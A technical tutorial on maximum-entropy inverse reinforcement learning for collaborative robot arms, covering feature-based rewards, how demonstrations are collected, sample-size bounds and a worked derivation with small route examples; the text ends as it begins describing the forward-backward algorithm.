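# Learning task objectives from human demonstrations: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its use in collaborative robots

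## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. These methods produce a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions and that a machine can use to plan its own behaviour. The name reflects that this reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error how to collect the most reward. Economists work on a closely related problem when they estimate preferences from sequences of choices, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

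### Robots that work beside people

A collaborative robot is designed to share a workspace with people, without a cage. Powerful industrial arms can injure anyone within reach, so factories have mostly confined them to predefined jobs and specially trained the staff who work near them. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how lighter, compliant arms, which give way when pushed, make other uses possible, such as helping an operator on a production line or reducing the physical load on a care worker.

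A caged welding arm may repeat one motion for years, which spreads the cost of programming it over a very large number of parts. An arm that works beside a technician has to adapt to frequent changes, such as a new product variant, a different order of assembly, or a left-handed colleague on the next shift. Calling in an engineer for every change can easily cost more than the robot saves. The people who know how the job should be done usually cannot program a robot, but they can do the job while the robot records it.

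### States, rewards and features

Suppose an arm carries a tray of bolts from a shelf to a bench where a technician is working. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). A state *s* is everything relevant to the task at one moment, including where the gripper and the technician are and whether the gripper holds the tray. An action *a* is something the arm can do next, such as moving left or opening the gripper. The next state *s′* is uncertain because the technician may move or the tray may slip, so the model gives each possible next state a transition probability P(s′|s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

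The reward function R(s) gives each state a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average:

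V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Planning, or reinforcement learning where the transition probabilities are unknown, means finding the policy with the highest value.

It would be hopeless to set a separate reward for every state, so most of the work in this field builds the reward from features, which are measured properties of a state. Two will do for the tray. Feature φ₁ equals 1 at every time step until the tray arrives; φ₂ equals 1 whenever the gripper is within 30 centimetres of the technician. A linear reward adds them up with weights:

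R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s), or θ·φ(s) for short

Say there are three ways to the bench. The feature counts, the sums of each feature along the path, are as follows.

| Path | Time steps (φ₁) | Steps close to the technician (φ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 5 | 1 |
| Wide | 6 | 0 |

Without discounting, weights of −1 per step and −2 per close step give the direct path a total reward of −8, the middle path −7 and the wide path −6, so the arm should take the wide path. The wide path is still best if the weight on time steps is halved to −0.5. If the weight on closeness is reduced to −0.5 and the weight on time steps stays at −1, the direct path is best.

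An engineer could find good weights for two features by trial and error, but real tasks have many more features, and people who perform them well often cannot say how they weigh them. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving, which involves keeping a safe following distance and a reasonable speed, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane. They knew how to drive but did not believe they could write down the weights. They report that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

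*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) provides some direct evidence on how well hand-setting works. The paper used example paths to learn the costs (negative rewards) that an outdoor robot's route planner should attach to different terrain. For comparison, a trainer who knew the planner well and had already seen the resulting cost maps labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost. The cost map fitted to those labels looked sensible, but the routes planned on it were markedly worse than those planned with costs learned from the example paths.

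### Copying the action or recovering the reward

A demonstration, a recorded example of a person doing the task, can be used in two different ways. One is behavioural cloning, which treats the recording as labelled examples, with each state as an input and the action the person took as the correct answer. An ordinary supervised learner then fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. This method needs no reward, transition probabilities or planner, and it can work well. Osa and colleagues describe ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the 1980s in which a very small neural network learned to turn road images into steering commands and drove a vehicle across North America.

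Cloning is weak in states that the demonstrations don't cover, and a single wrong action can carry a robot into one. Ratliff and colleagues tried cloning on their route-planning task, with a classifier that predicted the next square of the map. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but the paths it produced matched the examples poorly. This is unsurprising because, if errors were independent, a classifier that is right 85 per cent of the time would get ten steps in a row right about once in five attempts.

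Inverse reinforcement learning fits the weights θ and leaves the choice of actions to a planner. If someone moves the shelf half a metre, a cloned mapping from gripper positions to motions may be useless, but the trade-off between time and closeness still holds, and the planner works out a new path. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the argument that a slight change in the environment, even in how noisy its transitions are, can make a policy fail without changing the reward.

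Abbeel and Ng measured the difference in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried reward. Moves failed at random 30 per cent of the time. They compared inverse reinforcement learning with three other methods. One repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere, while the other two learned a fixed way of choosing moves for each block. Inverse reinforcement learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. The first method needed far more, and the two block-based methods never reached that level. However, the test favoured inverse reinforcement learning, because the expert was optimal, the true reward was a weighted sum of the features supplied, and the learner knew the transition probabilities. A learner that doesn't know these probabilities has to estimate them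 or use a more elaborate method. The learner also has to solve the planning problem again each time the weights change.

Cloning has meanwhile been applied at a much larger scale. Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and developers train them largely on recorded demonstrations. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (pre-publication version, October 2026), Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues count these models among the leading examples of end-to-end design, in which one model replaces separate stages for perception, planning and control. They also teach structured, model-based methods, because they consider it often worthwhile to combine the two. A stated reward has uses that a larger cloned policy does not replace. If the arm passes too close to the technician, an engineer can find the weight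 on closeness and change it, and a safety reviewer can see that the weight exists. This is possible only when the reward is small and its features are named. Rawat and Rust point to Google Maps as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Its route-preference function has 360 million parameters, was fitted to 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A reward of that size is too large for anyone to read, but a planner can still apply it to journeys that nobody in the data made.

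### From Russell's question to maximum-margin planning

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied an early version of the problem in 1964, for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Its modern form dates from Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Russell was interested partly in modelling humans and animals, whose reward functions cannot be observed directly.

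Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms for MDPs and ran at once into the difficulty that has shaped the field since. They worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Relabel the actions so that the person's choice in every state is a₁. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and Pₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a. The person's policy is then optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

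(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The part (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state when the person's policy is followed from there on. The whole expression compares where a₁ leads, on average, with where a leads, and requires a₁ to do at least as well. Now set every reward to zero. The left side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the person did. The all-zero reward explains all behaviour, and so does any reward that is the same in every state.

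A further rule has to choose among the rewards that pass the test. Ng and Russell proposed preferring a reward that separates the person's policy from the alternatives as sharply as possible. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, describes a method that maximises the gap between the person's action and the next best one, caps the size of the rewards so that the gap cannot grow without limit, and penalises large rewards so that most states end up with none. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, does this efficiently. Ng and Russell rightly called these rules heuristics, because a technician who goes wide may care only slightly more about closeness than about time, and a rule that looks for the widest gap cannot take that into account.

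Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward altogether. If the reward is linear, the weights come out of the sum that defines value:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ)] = θ · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = θ·μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the list of discounted feature counts that the policy produces on average. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same value, under any weights at all. The result also holds approximately. Let μ_E be the expert's feature counts and suppose a learned policy comes within ε of them. Scale the unknown weights so that their length is at most 1. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

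|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |θ·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The learner can be ignorant of θ and still perform within ε of the expert as judged by θ.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. A mixture of the collected policies, with one chosen at random at the start of each run, matches the expert's counts to within ε. The numbers of rounds and demonstrations that are sufficient depend on the number of features, not the number of states, which makes large tasks feasible. The bound on demonstrations is still very conservative. For the two tray features, with γ = 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and 95 per cent confidence,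 it is about 1,750 demonstrations.

The algorithm did much better in practice than the proof guarantees. In a driving simulator, Abbeel or Ng drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). From each single recording, the algorithm produced a policy that visibly drove in the same style, though a person picked the final policy from the candidates by eye. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. These signs are reassuring, but the proof doesn't guarantee them. It covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. The proof also measures performance only on the listed features. If the true reward includes something that no feature measures, the possible shortfall grows with the size of what is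 missing.

Ratliff and colleagues dropped the assumption that a true reward underlies the behaviour and aimed only to reproduce the demonstrated paths, across many maps with different starts and goals. Their method, maximum-margin planning, finds the smallest weights under which each demonstrated path scores better than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the alternative's difference from the demonstration. One simple measure of difference counts the places an alternative visits that the teacher did not. This requirement rules out the all-zero reward, which gives no path any margin. To fit the weights, the algorithm plans the best path under the current weights, with a bonus for straying from the demonstration, compares that path's feature counts with the teacher's, and shifts the weights to reduce the difference. Trained on a single path that followed a road in a satellite image,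 the algorithm planned routes along roads in a region it had not seen, and it planned routes through trees when the training path kept under trees.

The margin requirements can contradict each other when the demonstrator is inconsistent. Suppose the technician carries the tray ten times, going wide on nine of them and, in a distracted moment, direct on the tenth. Nine demonstrations require the wide path to beat the direct one by a margin, and one requires the reverse. No weights can satisfy both requirements, because adding them together implies that zero exceeds a positive number. Ratliff and colleagues allow violations but penalise them, so the program still returns some weights. However, a planner using those weights picks one best path and gives no estimate of how often the technician would take another. Rawat and Rust, following later work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, attribute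 the problem to treating each demonstration as a clear winner, when real ones are noisy, sometimes poor, and shaped by things the features leave out. Dropping the margin but still requiring every demonstration to be optimal doesn't help. Both paths are then optimal only if the weights count a close step as exactly as bad as an extra time step, or count neither at all, whereas going wide nine times out of ten suggests that the technician prefers the wide path.

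A technician who goes wide every time shows only that a close step is worse than an extra time step, and any ratio above 1 between the two penalties fits that behaviour equally well. The exact ratio matters when the room changes. If a pillar closed the middle path and stretched the wide one to twelve steps, the arm should squeeze past the technician at a ratio of 1.1 but take the wide path at a ratio of 50.

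Feature matching is also ambiguous, because different behaviours can have the same feature averages. The ten mixed carries average 5.8 time steps and 0.2 close steps. A robot matches those averages if it takes the wide path nine times in ten and the direct path once, or if it takes the wide path four times in five and the middle path otherwise. The two behaviours are equally good by Abbeel and Ng's proof, although only one is like the technician's. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, selects from all such mixtures the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the demonstrated feature counts.

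## Describing the task and collecting demonstrations

Before fitting any weights, an engineer has to choose which features of the task the robot will record, and someone has to demonstrate the task. Both steps need care because maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) takes only feature averages from the demonstrations, so anything the features leave out has no effect on the result.

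### States, actions and features

The state has to contain everything that the features and the next state depend on. For the arm that carries bolts, it should probably include the technician's walking direction as well as position, since the model cannot otherwise predict where the technician will be a second later. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a state of 19 numbers for an arm that delivers a mug of coffee. The numbers give the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of a person, a laptop and the table.

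Actions can be small displacements of the gripper or moves chosen from a short list. A short list makes exact planning possible, but the number of states grows quickly when positions are represented as squares on a grid. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) needed 837,808 states for a mobile robot that approached people in a small room, although the robot had only nine actions. An assembly task usually needs a more compact description.

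The features should cover whatever the teacher might care about. If one is missing, the behaviour it explains will be attributed to the remaining features. For example, a teacher who takes a wide path to avoid a cable on the floor will seem to dislike closeness. With too many features, many weightings explain the same few demonstrations, and some fit only by coincidence. If the laptop and the person are on the same side of the table in every demonstration, the data cannot show which of them the teacher was avoiding.

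In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) used simulated users of assistive devices and found that leaving out features that mattered to the user sharply increased the error in predicted preferences, while irrelevant extra features did only modest harm. They suggest keeping any moderately plausible feature, without adding every available measurement. Their simulated users compared pairs of outcomes and gave no demonstrations, so the size of the effect may differ with demonstrations. The asymmetry still makes sense, because more data can push an unneeded feature's weight towards zero but cannot supply a missing feature.

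### Where the features come from

Hand-written features need few demonstrations and stay readable. They are often good enough for a workstation with a fixed layout, but they fail when the engineer doesn't foresee what matters. At the other extreme, a neural network can compute the reward directly from the raw state. Hwang and colleagues point out that this takes many demonstrations, because with fewer the network picks up accidental patterns in irrelevant details.

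*Learning* part of each feature is a compromise. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) keeps a hand-written base feature φᵢ, such as the tilt of a cup, and trains a network to adjust its value to the situation:

φ′ᵢ(s) = f(φᵢ(s), s), a number between 0 and 1

A tilted cup can then count for more near electronics than elsewhere. The reward weights still express the trade-off between features.

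Language models can also help, because a person who cannot put a number on a preference can often say what it concerns. In Masked IRL, a language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each of the 19 state values as relevant or irrelevant. Training then adds random noise to the irrelevant values and penalises any resulting change in the reward. In simulation, five demonstrations per preference were enough for good results. A model that received the instruction without the marks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

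Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the irrelevant values outright, but this worked poorly with the language model's marks, probably because the learner could not recover a value deleted by mistake. Given clear instructions, the language model found every relevant value, but about a fifth of the values it marked as relevant were not. Given only "Stay away", it missed 9 per cent of the relevant values, and nearly half of those it marked as relevant were not. A second language model then clarified such commands by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. This raised the share of correct marks from 53 to 71 per cent, though the share of relevant values missed also rose slightly, to 12 per cent. The clarified commands still led to rewards that worked better on new preferences.

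*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that lets a person repair the feature list in words. The person watches the robot and types, for example, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model writes code for a new feature that measures distance to the laptop, widens it to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. MaxEnt IRL then fits the weights to demonstrations. On seven small navigation tasks, scored from 0 (worst possible path) to 1 (best), FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and asking the language model for a complete new list in a single request scored as low as 0.64.

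Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm rated FLEX better than two rival systems at understanding their intent. However, the experimenters chose the preferences, which were easy to guess, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX does worse on personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also doesn't use what a phrase like "even further away" implies about the weights. The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

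In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the whole reward as program code, which an engineer can read and check. Their method repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. They tested it on simulated bodies, a grid world and phone apps, so it is unclear how well it would work for a robot arm beside a person.

### Recording the demonstrations

The most direct way to demonstrate a task is to put the arm in a mode where its motors cancel gravity and guide it by hand. The joint sensors record positions that the robot can certainly reach, and the teacher feels when a joint is at its limit. The recording does not include forces unless the arm has a force sensor. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, illustrate this problem with a hand-sanitiser pump. To press the pump, a position controller must aim below the point where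 the pump stops the gripper, but the recording contains only the stopping point. The teacher's hands can also block the camera, so Li and colleagues replayed each demonstration to get clean images.

The researchers used behavior cloning to train policies on one person's demonstrations, with 100 demonstrations per task from each device. Hand guidance gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but not for pressing the pump. For inverse reinforcement learning, missing force data is a problem only if a feature depends on it, such as how hard the gripper presses on a part.

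In teleoperation, the teacher steers the arm with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or tracked hand movements. The system records the actual commands and the teacher can stand at a safe distance, but usually cannot feel contact. The device also affects the motion. A joystick, for example, favours straight lines. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach three tasks with each of three methods, giving 168 demonstrations. The table shows how often a replay succeeded and how long the average demonstration took.

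| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88%, 17 s | 99%, 26 s | 93%, 38 s |
| Measuring with a probe | 83%, 20 s | 80%, 39 s | 72%, 42 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58%, 24 s | 53%, 65 s | 49%, 75 s |

Replay success shows only whether the robot can repeat a recording, but a learned reward has to do more than that. The durations are more informative, since the same people took almost three times as long to wrap the cable by joystick as by hand. If time is one of the features, a reward fitted to the joystick data will make these people seem far more patient than they are, which is a reason to be careful about mixing devices. Li and colleagues got their best cloned policies by combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with virtual-reality ones, but cloning does not involve inferring preferences from slow motion.

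Motion capture uses markers or gloves to record a person's hands as they work at normal speed. It gives accurate positions but requires special equipment and provides neither contact forces nor robot commands. Video needs only a camera. Asali and Doshi (2024), in *Visual IRL for Human-Like Robotic Manipulation*, used a depth camera to film people sorting blemished onions from good ones. One neural network located the person's joints, and another estimated the positions of hidden joints. Asali and Doshi then fitted a reward using a neural-network method related to MaxEnt IRL. The learned behaviour matched the person's in 90.4 per cent of recorded steps, compared with 83.3 per cent for an older method that used a coarser description. The test involved only two people and ten trials.

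The robot's joints did not correspond one to one with those of a human arm, and its limbs had different lengths, so copying the person's joint angles put the gripper in the wrong place. Asali and Doshi held some joints still and adjusted the others until the gripper was within a centimetre of its target, which gave up some of the arm's range of movement. Features of the workspace, such as the distance between hand and technician, transfer to a robot much more easily than features of posture. Even with workspace features, a person may take the wide path because the short one requires an awkward twist of the wrist, which would not be a difficulty for the robot. Guiding the robot by hand avoids this problem, so it is a sensible default for a light arm that the teacher can safely reach.

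### How many demonstrations are enough

Let fⱼ(τ) be the sum of feature *j* along trajectory τ. From *m* demonstrations, the learner computes the average

f̃ⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ fⱼ(τᵢ)

as an estimate of what the person does in the long run. If the demonstrations are independent, the typical error is σⱼ/√m, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the count from one demonstration to the next. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations.

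Suppose that, in the long run, the technician takes the wide route in nine carries out of ten and the direct route in the rest. The number of close steps per carry then has a true average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With ten demonstrations, the typical error in the estimated average is 0.19, almost as large as the average itself, and about a third of such sets will contain no direct carry. With forty demonstrations, the typical error falls to 0.095.

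Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a guarantee that holds for any pattern of behaviour. If a feature count always lies between 0 and B, the chance that its average is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²/B²). With *k* features, the chance that at least one average is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

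m ≥ (B²/2ε²) ln(2k/δ)

For two features, a tolerance of a tenth of the range (ε = B/10) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to 50 × ln 80, or about 220 demonstrations. The number rises only to about 335 for twenty features and about 450 for two hundred, because *k* appears inside the logarithm. With two features, halving the tolerance raises the number to about 880.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for a similar case requires about 1,750 demonstrations, eight times as many. Limiting the combined error across features multiplies the number by *k*, here 2, and reserving half of the tolerance for the algorithm's own error multiplies it by 4. Both figures allow for counts that vary across their whole range, but real demonstrations usually vary much less. The calculation also assumes that the demonstrations start from the same mix of situations that the robot will face.

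### Which demonstrations to give

A robot may learn less from ten demonstrations of carrying an object from the same shelf than from five that start in different parts of the room. Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, tested whether novices can learn to choose useful demonstrations. In the study, 24 people used a joystick to teach a robot arm to trace a path through a maze on a whiteboard, starting from anywhere in a set zone. After each guided demonstration, the system tried out the learned movement from 56 points in the zone. It scored each point by how far from the goal the movement ended, its collisions and its time outside the workspace. From these scores it computed entropy, a measure of uncertainty with the form −Σ p log p. A headset then showed the teacher either a heat map of the entropy or just the point where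 it was highest.

Participants taught the robot without help, then with guidance for three rounds, then without help again on both the same maze and a reversed version. Sakr and colleagues defined efficiency as the share of starting points from which the robot succeeded, divided by the number of demonstrations. On the same maze, efficiency rose by 140 per cent in the heat-map group and 164 per cent in the single-point group. On the reversed maze, it rose by 146 and 198 per cent, respectively. The median number of demonstrations fell from 6 and 7 in the two groups to 4 in both. Most people started with a grid of points across the zone, and after training they concentrated on its corners.

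These percentages should be treated with some caution. Success rates hardly changed, so the medians alone would imply gains of about 50 to 75 per cent. All the participants received the training, so ordinary practice may also explain part of the improvement. Eight of the 24 felt they had become worse at teaching.

The arm in this study learned a model of the movement and did not learn a reward. The most useful demonstrations for learning a reward force the person to choose between features. For example, in the room where a pillar leaves only the direct path and a wide path that takes twelve steps, a single carry indicates whether the person minds one close step more or less than four time steps.

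### Learning from failed demonstrations

Most methods discard failed attempts, but Shiarlis and colleagues found a way to use them in a variant of MaxEnt IRL. Their algorithm adds together two sets of weights, θ_S for successes and θ_F for failures. It adjusts θ_S gradually until the robot's average feature counts match those of the successful demonstrations. For each feature, it also sets

θ_F = (robot's count − count in the failures) / λ

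Suppose the failed carries averaged three close steps and the robot's current policy averages one. The difference is −2, so closeness gets an extra penalty and the robot moves further from the failures. If good and bad carries both took about five time steps, the difference is close to zero and the weight on time barely changes. The number λ starts large and then shrinks, so the failures have little effect at first.

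The method did better than ordinary MaxEnt IRL in simulations of navigation and of a factory that shapes, paints and joins parts. Shiarlis and colleagues also collected 47 good trajectories from a real robot and, for safety, deliberately produced 59 bad ones in a simulator. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted one reward to each set, treated these two rewards as the true ones and generated new demonstrations from them. The method again did better, but these demonstrations were cleaner than those people provide. The failed demonstrations also showed consistently bad behaviour, whereas many real failures are accidents. If the tray slips because the gripper is oily, the robot could learn to avoid a path that had nothing wrong with it.

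### Signs of poor data

Some problems are visible in the recordings. In the study by Vanc and colleagues, demonstrations with long hesitation, repeated turning of the gripper or a missing final step were less likely to replay successfully. Good teachers seemed to plan the whole motion before they started, and second attempts were usually more direct. Li and colleagues measure consistency by comparing a teacher's actions in similar states. Large differences suggest hesitation or a poor grasp of the controls, though they can also mean that the state omits something the teacher was reacting to. Giving more demonstrations does not make up for poor quality. In the maze study, one teacher covered the whole starting zone with three smooth demonstrations, while another covered only 43 per cent of it with six.

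Listing the feature counts for each demonstration reveals other problems. If the technician was across the room in every recording, every path has zero close steps and the data contain no information about the weight on closeness. If two features always rise and fall together, the fit cannot separate their effects. If one teacher always takes a wide path and another always takes a direct one, the average of their feature counts describes neither teacher.

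## Fitting reward weights by maximum entropy

Many patterns of behaviour produce the same average feature counts, as the technician's ten mixed carries showed in the first section. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrated averages.

The entropy of a distribution, −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The technician's nine wide carries and one direct carry have an entropy of 0.33, and the mix of wide and middle paths with the same averages has an entropy of 0.50. Among all distributions with these averages, the highest entropy is 0.54, for a robot that takes the wide path 82.6 per cent of the time, the middle path 14.7 per cent and the direct path 2.6 per cent. Following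 the physicist Edwin Jaynes, Ziebart and colleagues argue for choosing this distribution because any other favours some paths for reasons that the averages do not contain.

The maximum-entropy distribution can still be wrong. This technician never took the middle path, but the feature averages don't show that, so the model gives the path a substantial probability. To capture this avoidance, an engineer would need to add another feature, such as whether a path runs through a narrow gap between two machines.

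### Deriving the path probabilities

The derivation here is for tasks with certain outcomes, in which an action in a given state always leads to the same next state; uncertain outcomes need the extension in the next section. Write f(τ) for the feature counts along trajectory τ and f̃ for their demonstrated average. The problem is to choose probabilities P(τ) that

maximise −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1

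where the sums run over every trajectory that completes the task. The usual tool for such a problem is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how strongly each constraint bears on the solution. Let θ hold one multiplier per feature, and let ν be the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. The function to work with is then

−Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + ν(Σ P(τ) − 1)

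At the maximum, its derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + ν = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives exp(θ·f(τ)) times exp(ν − 1). The second factor is the same for every trajectory and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ))

The sum Z(θ) is called the partition function. Exponentials are positive, so no probability is negative, and entropy is concave, so this solution is the maximum. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gives a similar but more general derivation that also covers uncertain outcomes.

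θ·f(τ) is the total undiscounted linear reward of a trajectory, so the multipliers are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. This is a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward relates to what the person does. Under this model, people usually take good paths, sometimes take worse ones, and rarely take very bad ones. The method can therefore handle the technician's one distracted carry, which led to contradictory requirements in maximum-margin planning.

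The formulas of Ziebart and colleagues and of Gammelli and colleagues give a distribution over trajectories and a single set of reward weights. Gammelli and colleagues, however, describe the method as finding a distribution over reward functions.

### The same weights from maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood leads to the same weights from another direction. Start from the exponential formula and look for the θ that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. For *m* demonstrations, the average log-probability is

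L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ln P(τᵢ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), which is the feature count that the model expects on average. The gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or demonstrated feature counts minus expected feature counts. If the demonstrations contain fewer close steps than the model expects, the weight on closeness goes down. The gradient is zero exactly when the expected counts match the demonstrated ones, which is the constraint in the entropy problem, so the two problems have the same solution.

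The matrix of second derivatives of L is the negative covariance matrix of the feature counts under the model. Variance is never negative, so L is concave, and any point where its gradient vanishes is a global maximum. The starting weights therefore do not affect how well the final model fits. Several sets of weights may fit equally well, because different rewards can produce the same distribution.

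*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same path formula and gradient. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the maximum-entropy distribution but replaces the linear reward with one based on distances.

### Three carrying routes

On each of the three paths in the earlier room, time steps and close steps add up to six. Adding the same number to both weights therefore does not change any path's probability, so no amount of data from that room could determine the two weights individually. Suppose instead that the technician moves to a bench nearer the shelf, with three routes to it, and carries the tray ten times.

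| Route | Length in steps | Steps near the person | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The averages are 3.5 steps of length and 0.8 steps near the person. Together with the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, these give three equations for three unknown probabilities. The only solution is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so in this small example there is nothing left for entropy to decide. Dividing one probability by another cancels Z and gives the weights directly:

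P(B)/P(A) = 6 = exp(θ₁ − θ₂)

P(C)/P(B) = 1/2 = exp(2θ₁ − θ₂)

Taking logarithms and subtracting the first equation from the second gives θ₁ = −ln 12, or about −2.48, so θ₂ = −ln 72, or about −4.28.

One close step is therefore as bad as 1.72 time steps. Route B has one fewer close step than route A and takes one more time step, so its total reward is higher, at −11.7 against −13.5. Route C has one fewer close step than B but takes two more time steps, which lowers the total to −12.4. A planner with these weights picks route B.

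The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Doubling both weights leaves B the best route but raises its probability from 60 to 78 per cent, while halving them lowers it to 47 per cent. Larger weights therefore describe a person who chooses the best route more consistently.

Real tasks have no such shortcut, and a program has to follow the gradient. Starting from θ = (0, 0), all three routes are equally likely, so the model expects a length of 3.33 and one close step. The first gradient is

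(3.5 − 3.33, 0.8 − 1) = (+0.17, −0.20)

The sign for length is positive even though the final weight on length is strongly negative. The technician's routes are slightly longer than routes picked at random, but only because staying away from the person takes extra steps. At zero weights, the model does not yet account for the technician's preference for keeping that distance.

Suppose the program changes the weights by half the gradient at each step. After one step, the model gives route C a probability of 42 per cent, and its expected length is 3.57. This is more than the technician's 3.5, so the gradient for length is now negative. The weight on length falls below zero at the fifth step, and both weights fall from then on. A positive weight early in the fit is therefore not evidence that the person likes long routes.

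Plain gradient steps of this size take several hundred rounds to come within 0.1 of the final weights because the likelihood is almost flat in one direction. Longer routes have fewer close steps, so lowering both weights together barely changes the predictions. Snoswell and colleagues use L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature and handles such flat directions much better.

The flatness also means that ten demonstrations determine the weights poorly. If the technician had taken A twice and B five times, the weights would have been about (−1.43, −2.34). Their ratio would have changed only from 1.72 to 1.64, but their magnitudes would have fallen by more than 40 per cent. If the technician had never taken A, no finite weights would maximize the likelihood, because making A less likely would always increase it.

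The usual remedy is to let each expected count differ from the demonstrated average by up to a tolerance βⱼ. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty, Σ βⱼ|θⱼ|, from the likelihood. The typical sampling error is a natural choice of tolerance. For ten carries, it is about 0.32 for length and 0.19 for close steps. Picking routes at random would give averages that differ from the technician's by only 0.17 and 0.20, so with these tolerances the fit would leave the weight on length at zero and the weight on closeness very near it. This is reasonable, because a split of 1, 6 and 3 could quite easily come from someone with no preference.

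### Adding up paths without listing them

Computing the gradient requires the expected feature counts, which depend on every path. With two choices at each of thirty steps, there are more than a billion paths. The algorithm avoids listing them by working through the states twice, once backward from the goal and once forward from the start.

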